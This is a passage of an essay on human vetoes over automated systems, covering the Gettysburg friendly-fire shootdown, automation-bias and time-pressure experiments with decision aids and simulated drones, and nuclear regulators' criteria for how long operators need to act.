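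Part of the reason is that the staff had very little time to veto the engagement. The cruiser's crew announced it as they were about to fire, so most of the time for a decision had gone before the staff heard of it. The staff then had to match a track number to a particular jet, realise that the crew were wrong, and get an order to them before the missile reached the jet.

The people who knew the jet was friendly were also on a different ship from those with the authority to fire. Shukla points out that a commander on the carrier controlled the fighters, while the cruiser controlled missile defence. The carrier's approach controllers were expecting the jet that the cruiser was shooting at. Eyer says that at least one person on the carrier announced on the air-defence circuit that it was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to notice amid the other traffic. TWZ adds that the cruiser's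 crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Unlike a veto on the spot, a veto from outside the ship must first reach someone who can stop the missile. Several people that night recognized that the jets were friendly, but their messages did not stop either missile.

The battle watch captain may also have hesitated because a mistaken order to hold fire could have left the whole group open to attack. Houthi missiles had been arriving for hours, and the cruiser's crew were supposed to have the best air picture. An officer needs strong evidence to overrule them, and it usually comes too late to act on.

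The investigators, however, found that watch officers across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

This argument is persuasive for the first shot only if it includes the hours beforehand, when people could have corrected the labels on the jets or reported the broken IFF. Nobody on the carrier could have relied on overruling a launch in under 40 seconds. The second shot is harder to excuse. Forty seconds is tight, but an officer who has practised stopping an engagement can say "hold fire" in two seconds and does not need to be certain first. Lack of time cannot explain almost five minutes of silence. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet that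 night, though it did not fire, so even a late order might have mattered.

### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help restore it. Their judgment of the captain is much harsher than the Navy's verdict on the captain of the Vincennes.

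Eyer objects that the Navy tends to blame a "sacrificial captain" and leave wider problems alone. The objection has some force, because Eyer says nobody had told the crew about the software faults. But the crew knew that the IFF kept failing, and the captain of the group's air-defence ship could have insisted on reporting the failures and on stricter checks before firing. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted some of the blame for not assessing how much risk the group was carrying.

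The cruiser and the carrier also had little practice together. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A strike group official told investigators that their joint training at sea had lasted two days, which left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists this lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake.

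Planning for the strike was no better. The carrier's airmen could not recall anyone from the cruiser's air-defence team attending the rehearsal meeting. The Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters and ships would hand over targets. When commanders switched strike jets to air defence that evening, the cruiser's captain was surprised and called superiors with concerns. Good planning could have given the crew a list of aircraft still to land, which they could have checked without a working data link.

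The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. It found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. It has also started 15 training initiatives and set up an office to build lessons from accidents into future training. Shukla reports that the Navy also tightened its air-defence procedures and sharply reduced flying after the incident. The Navy has not published the disciplinary measures.

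The IFF repairs and joint training address the most important failures, because they would help the crew make the right decision before firing. For an outside veto to work, the watch staff would also need to practise stopping a friendly ship's engagement on incomplete evidence, and ships would need to practise obeying at once.

### Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026

In March 2026 Kuwait shot down three US F-15Es after mistaking them for Iranian threats, and all six crew members survived, according to Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*. A Kuwaiti fighter reportedly fired the shots. On 4 December a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, and the US military at first suspected an Iranian missile. In a preliminary assessment two days later, US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Lee, 2026, *US Says F-16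 Fighter Downed Near Strait of Hormuz*). The full investigation continues. If pilots fired in both cases, removing automatic fire from ships and missile batteries would not have saved these jets. But pilots also depend on IFF and shared data to identify targets, so faulty equipment may still have contributed.

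## Experiments on whether operators use a veto

The Patriot shootdowns show that people who can stop a machine sometimes fail to stop its mistakes, but not how often, because nobody counts the mistakes that crews catch. In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail on purpose and record whether people catch the failure. Most such experiments test one part of a veto, such as whether people notice a failure or check a recommendation. Only a few use a machine that acts unless somebody stops it.

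### Missed events and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

The best-known measurement of both comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge stayed in the red for 10 seconds, and a student who didn't respond in that time had missed it.

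Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Type of event | Number | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
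|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid did not announce the event | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" comes from subtracting the other two figures from the total. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while the others missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at a gauge or the map would have shown that they were wrong. Nine of 39 students followed all six, and only one followed none. (In one passage Skitka gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, which would mean they missed 35%. But the totals in the table add up only if they missed 41%.)

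The aid still improved the students' overall score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having if every mistake matters equally, but not if a mistake on those 12 events does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on the other 88. At the students' error rates, the aid would have stopped improving the overall score once it failed on about a fifth of events.

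The students relied on the aid even though they had noticed that it was unreliable. They guessed that it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain these results. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more mistakes of both kinds. The aid didn't free much attention for other work, since the students who had it were no better with the joystick than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

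Professional pilots have made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

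The students and pilots had to act to follow a wrong instruction, whereas under a restricted-time veto an operator can make the same mistake by doing nothing. People who seldom check a recommendation before carrying it out are unlikely to check more carefully when the machine will carry it out for them.

### Four drones and a 30-second veto

An experiment at MIT came much closer to a real veto window. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The participants were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, with an average age of 26. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. These events included new threats on a drone's route and changes to a commander's orders.

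The drones flew themselves in every version of the experiment. The versions differed in how much help the operator got with the schedule and the weapons. Three people used each version.

| Version | Level | Help from the computer | Default action at a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | A table of times and targets | No shot |
| Passive | 2 | The same information on a coloured timeline | No shot |
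| Active | 4 | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and schedule changes suggested | No shot |
| Super-active | 6 | The timeline, with automatic arming and firing | The drone fires |

In the super-active version, the computer fired when an armed drone was at its planned target within the permitted time. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a coloured box appeared next to that drone's timeline, which the operator could use to veto the action. The mission ran about four times faster than a real strike, but the clock in one session's screenshots suggests that the 30 seconds were not sped up.

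The veto mattered when commanders cancelled a target during the mission. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, explains that the cancellation appeared as a red message in a chat window, with a sound. The computer's firing rule covered only the drone's position, the weapon and the time, so the operator had to compare each shot with the updated orders. A veto should be most valuable in this situation, because the operator has information that the computer does not use.

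Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy mission and one in the quiet mission. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in the busy mission and about two in the quiet one, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%. The number of chances depended on where each operator had sent the drones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), and it is fairly convincing because the same people flew both missions.

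The operators with the veto did well on most other measures. In the busy mission they scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the manual or passive groups. Their drones spent the least time waiting for attention. These operators also had the best grasp of the current situation, but were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next.

However, the operators using management by exception destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of automation bias, suggesting that the operators were content to let the computer fire and did not check its shots against the new orders. The executive summary of the full report also mentions the greater number of wrong strikes but omits that the difference was not significant.

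### What 12 people can and cannot show

The p-value for the effect of the version on wrong strikes was 0.878. If the four versions were equally safe, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that the veto version was more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the versions were equally safe. With three people and nine opportunities per group, a version with a 10% risk of a wrong strike at each opportunity would produce at least as many wrong strikes as a version with a 30% risk about one time in five.

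The manual group's results are also a problem for the explanation that operators trusted the automatic shot. Like the veto group, the manual group made more wrong strikes than the passive and active groups, but its members had to arm and fire every weapon themselves.

A simpler explanation, which may cover both groups, is that some operators read the cancellations late or missed them. The cancellations arrived in the chat window, where Mitchell and colleagues also measured how quickly operators answered questions. The manual and super-active groups were equally slow, and the other two were faster. If slow reading caused the mistakes, a veto group that trusted the computer less might have made the same ones. This is only a possibility, because it rests on the same tiny groups.

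The experiment shows that a 30-second veto does not guarantee that people will use it. Trained operators still let some strikes go ahead, even though the cancellation was on their screen and a sound drew attention to it. Mitchell and colleagues found that 63% of the time drones spent waiting in the quiet mission, and 72% in the busy one, was because the operator had not realised that they needed attention. This was far more than the time operators spent giving commands or dealing with other drones first. One overloaded operator left a drone circling at a target for nearly five minutes before noticing, which is several times longer than a 30-second veto window.

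Some overloaded operators concentrated on one or two drones and temporarily ignored the rest, while others tried to keep up with all four. In the two sessions that Cummings and Mitchell compare, the operator who concentrated on two drones at a time missed three targets, and the one who tried to watch all four missed six. Ignoring some of the drones was a sensible way to handle the mission, but under management by exception, a drone can still fire when nobody is watching it.

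Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception, despite its high scores, may be unsuitable for releasing weapons and more suitable for tasks such as reconnaissance. There were too few wrong strikes to establish this. A stronger argument is that the mission score only deducted points for striking a cancelled target, whereas a real strike could kill civilians or friendly troops. Management by exception can score well on average and still be a bad choice if its rare mistakes kill people.

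### Consent and exception in the laboratory

Earlier drone research had favoured management by consent. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared it with manual control and management by exception in a target search with simulated vehicles. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) report in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that consent had clear advantages over both. Cummings and Mitchell add that operators in the 2002 study controlled up to four vehicles, and that a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference.

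The MIT result does not contradict the 2002 study, because the two experiments tested different things. Cummings and Mitchell treat their active version, which had the worst scores, as the closest to management by consent. However, that version suggested changes to the schedule, and operators still fired the weapons by hand. No computer in the MIT experiment proposed a shot and waited for approval, so the results cannot show whether people approve shots more carefully than they veto them.

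The active version failed because its highlighting drew operators' attention to busy periods far ahead, a problem that had little to do with consent. Operators responded by asking headquarters to postpone targets. Requests made 15 minutes early almost always succeeded, but last-moment requests never did. Operators kept asking anyway, neglected their other drones, and often ended up with a worse schedule than before. The manual group had no highlighted forecasts and did better by dealing with whatever came next.

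The experiments also automated different parts of the work. Cummings and Mitchell point out that Ruff and colleagues applied a single level of automation to the whole job, from flying to managing the mission. An advantage for consent in that experiment might therefore come from any part of the job. In the MIT experiment, flying and navigation stayed the same and only the help with the mission changed.

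Differences in time pressure may also explain some of the disagreement. In the response-time model, consent and a veto differ only when time runs out, so an experiment that gives people plenty of time should find little difference between them. One that overloads its participants should find more missed opportunities under consent and more uncaught mistakes under a veto. A single performance score can hide this trade-off, because the two kinds of failure may cancel out.

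In a later experiment at the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarised in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), people planned routes for one or three simulated drones at three levels of automation. They took longest when automation was high because, unlike Skitka's students, they spent time checking the imperfect recommendations. With a short veto window, such careful operators could run out of time before they finished checking, and the machine would act anyway.

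In two further experiments, participants assigned new photography jobs to drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. They performed better when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun think people in the mixed arrangement lost track of what the automation would do at each step. Hawley describes a similar confusion in his account of the order that led to the firing on the F/A-18 in 2003. Assigning each function its own level of automation is logical in theory, but the operator then has to remember all the levels.

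### What a shorter deadline does

None of these experiments varied the length of the veto window. Other researchers have shortened the time people have to make a decision with a computer's help, and the effects have been inconsistent.

In a Tomahawk missile exercise, time pressure made people turn to the computer more often. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed 16 participants, mostly MIT students, who could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the fixed rules, such as using the right warhead, but was usually not the best possible. Participants had five minutes in one session. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

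The odds of using the computer were twice as high in the session with the late change (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). This does not mean that people obeyed it blindly, as their overall performance and their three most common sequences of actions for solving the problem did not change significantly. The best result under pressure came from a participant who accepted the computer's plan as good enough and then improved one pair of missiles by hand. Others refused to use the computer because they thought they could do better, and some said afterwards that they should have used it but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

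The comparison also mixes two changes. Participants had less time and also had to throw away a plan that followed the old priorities. They might have asked for help with that even without a tight deadline.

Pathologists use AI to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) compared 280 such assessments made under time pressure with 280 made without it. Average reliance on the AI was slightly higher under time pressure, at 0.55 compared with 0.49, on a scale from 0 (no agreement with the AI's advice) to 1 (complete agreement). If the score measures how far people move towards the advice, someone who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would settle on about 50% without time pressure and 51% with it. Confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it.

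The order in which people see the advice also seems to matter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure answered faster and over-relied more on the AI when they saw its recommendation first than in the other arrangements. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. People who over-relied on the AI were also faster in general. A veto system always puts the machine's answer first, because the operator can only veto an action that is already planned.

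Time pressure can also make people worse at using good advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure lowered overall accuracy. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice less often, and those who started with a right answer were less likely to keep it when the advice was wrong. The paper attributes this to stressed participants relying more on the AI, but more reliance by itself should have made them switch to correct advice more often. The results fit better with people becoming worse at telling good advice from bad.

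Extra time does not always help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision were more likely to stick to their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong, but they were also more likely to reject the AI's answer when the AI was right. The researchers did not assign people to fast or slow decisions, so harder questions or more sceptical participants could explain part of this. But the pattern suggests that deliberation helps partly because it makes people more willing to disagree with the AI, whether or not it is wrong.

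When a machine is usually right, a longer veto window can add more vetoes of good actions than of wrong ones. Suppose a longer window means that operators stop 60% of wrong actions instead of 40%, but also block 5% of good actions instead of 2%. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, they would stop two more wrong actions and block about 30 more good ones. That could easily be worthwhile for missile strikes, but probably not for collision advisories.

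The Tomahawk and pathology results do not support a general rule that people defer to the machine under time pressure. The pathology shift was small, and the Tomahawk planners used the computer more without getting worse results. People in these studies had to produce an answer themselves before time ran out, and none of the studies measured what happens when the deadline passes and the machine acts, which is the main danger of a short veto window.

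### Remedies that researchers have tried

Skitka's second experiment tested an obvious remedy, adding a second person. It compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews, using the same simulated flights and another aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each crew, one student flew while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to imitate a copilot's other duties.

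Adding a second person made no significant difference. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, whether they worked alone or in pairs, and pairs were just as likely to follow wrong instructions. If two people watched independently and each missed 30% of events, both would miss the same event only 9% of the time, far less often than the pairs did. Perhaps each student left the watching to the other, or both left it to the aid. The copilots' arithmetic may also have kept them from looking at the gauges.

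Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Some participants learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of mistake it causes. According to the summary of the published study by Skitka and colleagues, training on automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed unannounced events.

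This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives people something definite to check, and the training tells them to check it. An event that the aid misses gives them no cue, so they have to keep scanning the instruments, which is much harder to sustain. A veto window is more like a wrong instruction, provided the operator notices it opening. Training people to check each proposed action could therefore help, but it won't help them notice a missile or aircraft that the machine missed.

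Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. This did not reduce the number of events they missed, as expected, because when the aid missed an event it displayed no instruction and so no "Verify". Since the word appeared with every instruction, it also could not show participants which ones to doubt.

A better display can show people where to look. In a study by Porat and colleagues, five experienced military drone operators first checked the health of five simulated drones by comparing figures on a screen with a paper list, which took an average of five minutes per drone. The researchers then put all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults in about five seconds. With ten drones, the time was still two minutes.

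The new display cut the time operators took to notice a fault from minutes to seconds, but it did not help them find the cause, which had taken about 13 minutes with the old display. The faster warning would greatly help an operator who could safely stop a drone without knowing the cause, but one who had to decide whether a fault justified abandoning a mission would still need several minutes. The same five people tried each version in turn, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but it could hardly explain a drop that large.

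Displays can also show how confident the machine is. The MIT drone experiment illustrates the need. Its active version highlighted busy periods five minutes ahead, which were very likely to occur, in the same way as those 10 to 15 minutes ahead, which were much less certain. Operators under heavy workload treated them all as equally likely. Cummings and Mitchell blame the display for not showing uncertainty, but they did not test a version that did. The usefulness of such a display would also depend on how accurately the machine estimates its own confidence, and a machine that mistakes a Tornado for a missile might be highly confident.

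Another option is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* suggests this order for people who rely too much on the AI, because it slows them down and can improve their accuracy. The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than an operator with 30 seconds to stop a launch. A designer could still partly apply it by showing the operator an aircraft's raw track before the computer's label for it, if the track appears early enough.

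Higher stakes do not reliably improve how people use an AI's advice. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, people who stood to lose money spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet they used the advice less appropriately overall. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake also accepted wrong advice more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who are afraid of making a mistake may take more care, but they may also feel safer agreeing with the machine.

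### Students and frequent failures

Most of these experiments used students, who had an hour or two of practice and little to lose. Jamieson and Skraaning raised the same concern about research on levels of automation. Trained operators know their equipment far better and would face serious consequences for a mistake, so these experiments may overstate how often people accept a wrong instruction. In the false engine fire, however, pilots who knew exactly what they should check still shut down the engine, which suggests that experience gives only limited protection.

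The frequency of failures probably biases the results in the other direction. Skitka's aid went wrong on 12 of 100 events, and the students noticed that it was unreliable but still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. An operator who has seen a machine work correctly for years has much less reason to expect a mistake, and might follow even more.

Researchers stage frequent failures because rare ones are impractical to study. The 40 students with the aid encountered 480 failures in total. With one failure per 1,000 events, they would have encountered about four, too few to measure anything. Researchers can instead analyse only the first failure each person encounters, because people are less suspicious before it than after it. This gives one useful observation per person, so the experiment needs many more participants.

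The evidence in laboratory tasks is also unusually clear. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, and the drone operators received an explicit message that a target was off the list. An operator with ambiguous evidence, like the Patriot lieutenant in the Tornado case, can check all of it and still approve the wrong shot.

For these reasons, 41% and 65% are not reliable estimates of how often real operators fail. They are better evidence that people can miss a machine's mistake even when the contrary evidence is on the screen. A designer who wants to rely on a veto needs to test it with the people who will use it, at their normal workload and with unexpected failures, and time their responses.

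## Nuclear plants: how long an operator must be given

Nuclear regulators have worked since the 1970s on how many minutes a person needs to act reliably, which designers of veto windows often guess. A plant's safety analysis may rely on a human action only if the time available exceeds the time the action requires, with a margin. Otherwise the owner has to automate the function or change the design.

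These rules cover actions that people must take, such as starting a pump or opening a valve. If an operator runs out of time to veto a machine, the machine goes ahead, whereas a reactor operator who runs out of time leaves the job undone. A veto also means disagreeing with equipment that is usually right, which these rules don't cover. But both tasks involve noticing, judging and acting, and the nuclear industry has tried harder than any other to measure in minutes how long these steps take.

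### From five minutes to thirty

The US standard is the American Nuclear Society's ANSI/ANS-58.8. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) describe an early draft in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*. Under that draft, designers could count only on automatic systems after the first alarm for 5 minutes in fairly common faults, 10 minutes in infrequent ones and 20 minutes in the most severe, such as a major loss of coolant. They then had to allow the operator at least 45 seconds to work each switch or valve and check that it had responded. The published standard raised this to one minute.

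Suppose an infrequent fault requires four manipulations. Under the draft, the designer had to allow 10 minutes plus 45 seconds for each manipulation, or 13 minutes, plus the time the equipment needs to take effect. If the plant would reach a safety limit after 12 minutes, the function had to be automatic.

The standard also lets designers leave an action to an operator only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quotes this condition in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997). GlobalSpec's catalogue entry for the 1994 edition adds that the intervals are minimums for plant design, not times for procedures or training.

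The newest edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for "time-limited manual actions". These are actions tied to a plant's licence or to design-basis events, the accidents a plant must be built to withstand.

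Many other countries use a single grace period, during which the plant must stay safe without human help. Japan has traditionally used 10 minutes and Germany 30. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets about 30 minutes. For comparison, it cites the 30 minutes that the association of western European regulators (WENRA) uses for reactors. It also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's examples for conservative analyses of design-basis accidents, which are 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

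WENRA's European rule counts 30 minutes from the start of the fault, while ONR's British rule counts them from the moment the plant alerts the operator. If the alarm comes four minutes into a fault, the operator shouldn't have to act before minute 34 under the British rule, or before minute 30 under the European one.

US practice has been more flexible. An industry paper with comments by NRC staff (NRC 2008) lists several actions that plants were allowed to count on operators taking in less than 15 minutes, including starting the emergency feedwater by hand after a pipe break. The paper proposed that operators who saw two separate alarms would need almost no time to diagnose the problem. An NRC reviewer objected that this was unrealistic, because a serious fault combined with a computer failure would set off a cascade of alarms.

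None of these round numbers has strong evidence behind it. ONR acknowledges that its 30-minute figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety advised against using the US standard to settle the issue, because it could not review the standard's technical basis.

ONR defends the 30 minutes as a design rule. People are most likely to make mistakes just after an alarm, when they are under stress and don't yet understand the situation, so the rule requires designers to build safety systems that need no operator action for that long. A fixed number is also harder for a plant's owner to argue down than an estimate made for one plant.

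The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation accepts shorter times for simple cases. A crane driver, for example, is already handling the load, has only a few clear faults to recognise and always responds by stopping the crane. Some vetoes are like this, but only if stopping is always safe. Stopping a missile launch isn't always safe, because a ship may be lost if its operator wrongly vetoes a defensive launch.

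### Timing a crew and adding a margin

The NRC's method for testing human actions is clearest in its guidance on fires. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables for both the main and backup safety equipment. The NRC then required owners to separate the main equipment from the backup, for example with a barrier that could withstand fire for three hours. Many owners instead planned to send someone to operate the equipment by hand, often without the NRC's approval.

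The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) explains how its staff should judge such plans. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if it succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate.

To show that an action is feasible, the plant runs a timed demonstration. A randomly chosen crew responds to simulated alarms, finds the right procedure and summons field operators from wherever they would normally be. The field operators fetch their tools from the usual places and walk to the equipment. Managers should not pick the most recently trained crew, lay the tools out beforehand or loosen a valve wheel that tends to stick. The plant should generally not count on the action if smoke could seriously affect visibility.

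The plant then has to allow for whatever the demonstration left out. In a real fire, operators may face locked doors, hoses, water on the floor or a faulty radio, and some will be frightened, or will be slowed by breathing apparatus.

In 2004 the NRC asked six experts how much time to add. In one of their examples, an operator has to pull fuses to keep a fire from opening relief valves and letting coolant escape from the reactor.

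| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 |
| Brief the operator | 1 |
| Walk to the cabinet | 1 |
| Find and pull the fuses | 1 |
| Report to the control room | 1 |
| Total in the demonstration | 9 |
| Total after doubling | 18 |
| Time available | 20 |

The experts first wanted to add from 1 to 30 minutes. After discussing their reasons, they narrowed the range to 9 to 18 minutes, which the NRC summarised as a factor of about two. The doubled time fits within the 20 minutes available, so the action passes.

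It passes only narrowly, and the experts' figures suggest that it fails. Their revised additions average 11.5 minutes, for a total of 20.5 minutes, and two of the six experts had totals above 20. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they had heard one another's estimates before revising their own. The NRC includes the exercise as an illustration and does not require a factor of two.

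Even so, a demonstration is much better than an estimate made at a desk. In an extreme case the NRC mentions, planners expected a complex job to take 30 minutes, and a fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. The NRC also warns that a simple pass-or-fail test may not be possible if the action is complicated and only tens of minutes are available. Veto windows in aircraft and air defence are far shorter than tens of minutes.

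Owners can also make an operator action fit the time available by changing the assumptions. At Prairie Island in Minnesota, engineers found in 1995 that an emergency pipe could not supply enough cooling water when the river was low. To give operators time to shut off less important equipment, the owner assumed that a canal would keep working for an hour after an earthquake, though it was not built to withstand one. The NRC took enforcement action.

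At Salem in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source before a tank ran dry. The NRC had approved a procedure with more than 10 manual actions, but in 1996 the owner changed it and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes after a small leak. At a minute each, ten actions would take up nearly all of that time. The most difficult case was a valve failing to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce this failure, so the owner lacked adequate evidence that crews could manage it in time.

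### The time-reliability curve

A 30-minute grace period assumes that an operator can't be relied on at all before minute 30 but is dependable from then on. Risk analysts prefer a curve that shows the chance of failure falling with time. The best-known one comes from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), written for the NRC. For a single abnormal event, it plots the estimated chance that a control-room crew has not yet made a diagnosis against the time since a clear signal that something is wrong.

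| Minutes after the signal | Estimated chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 | Certain |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 |

Swain and Guttmann estimated that between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra 10 minutes makes failure ten times less likely. Their uncertainty bounds are wide, a factor of 10 either way at 30 minutes and a factor of 30 at 60 minutes. They also gave a more cautious curve for a first rough analysis, with a 1 in 100 chance of failure at 30 minutes.

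The numbers came from expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann themselves called them speculative. Very few crews had faced a real accident, and a simulator study could hardly have confirmed the lowest failure probabilities on the curve. To show with 95% confidence that crews fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

The NRC used similar guesses in its own planning. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1982 assessment assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The NRC considered requiring more automation on this basis, but closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because training and emergency procedures had improved.

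Simulator data from the same period show that response time depends heavily on the event. Beare and colleagues recorded 24 crews from three power companies responding to ten faults at a simulated boiling-water reactor. The table gives the time to the crew's first correct action for six of the faults.

| Fault | Wait in the draft standard | Typical crew | 95% of crews within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump stops | 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 55 seconds |
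| Condenser tube leaks | 5 minutes | 75 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Condenser loses vacuum | 5 minutes | 185 seconds | 387 seconds |
| Outside power fails | 10 minutes | 12 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Steam relief valve fails | 10 minutes | 89 seconds | 350 seconds |
| Fuel is damaged | 20 minutes | 7 seconds | 22 seconds |

The draft standard allowed the most time for the most severe faults, but severity did not predict how long crews took to respond. They responded to damaged fuel within seconds because the alarms were specific and the required action was simple. They took longer to respond to the relief valve fault, partly because someone had to walk to a back panel and read a temperature recorder. The loss of vacuum gave only vague early signs, and its response times were measured from the start of the fault rather than from an alarm.

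A designer who relied on the typical crew would allow too little time, because the 95% figure was two to eight times the typical one across the ten faults. The times also come from calm crews in a simulator and are for the first of three or four people to act, so one person working alone would probably be slower.

Later methods start from the particular action instead of a general curve. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes one called HCR/ORE, which uses the median response time. The method subtracts the delay before the first cue and the time needed to carry out the action from the total time available, which leaves the time for thinking. The same lognormal formula as in the simple model of the veto then gives the chance that a crew takes longer than that.

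For the condenser leak, the simulator data imply a log standard deviation of about 0.89. If a crew has 10 minutes, the formula gives a 1% chance of running out of time, compared with 10% in the handbook. This doesn't prove that the handbook is too pessimistic, because the leak was a familiar fault and a crew may take its first correct action before it has fully diagnosed the problem.

The formula also accounts only for crews that respond too slowly, not those that settle on the wrong explanation. Beare and colleagues' limited data on omitted actions gave an error rate of more than 5%, and more time would not necessarily have corrected those errors. At Halden in Norway, researchers later gave 14 crews two simulated versions of a burst steam-generator tube. One crew missed the time limit in the straightforward version, and seven missed it when another fault hid the usual signs.

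### Three Mile Island and the hasty override

The crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had far more than 30 minutes to act. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. The operators thought the valve had shut because a light in the control room went out, but this meant only that the valve had received the command to close.

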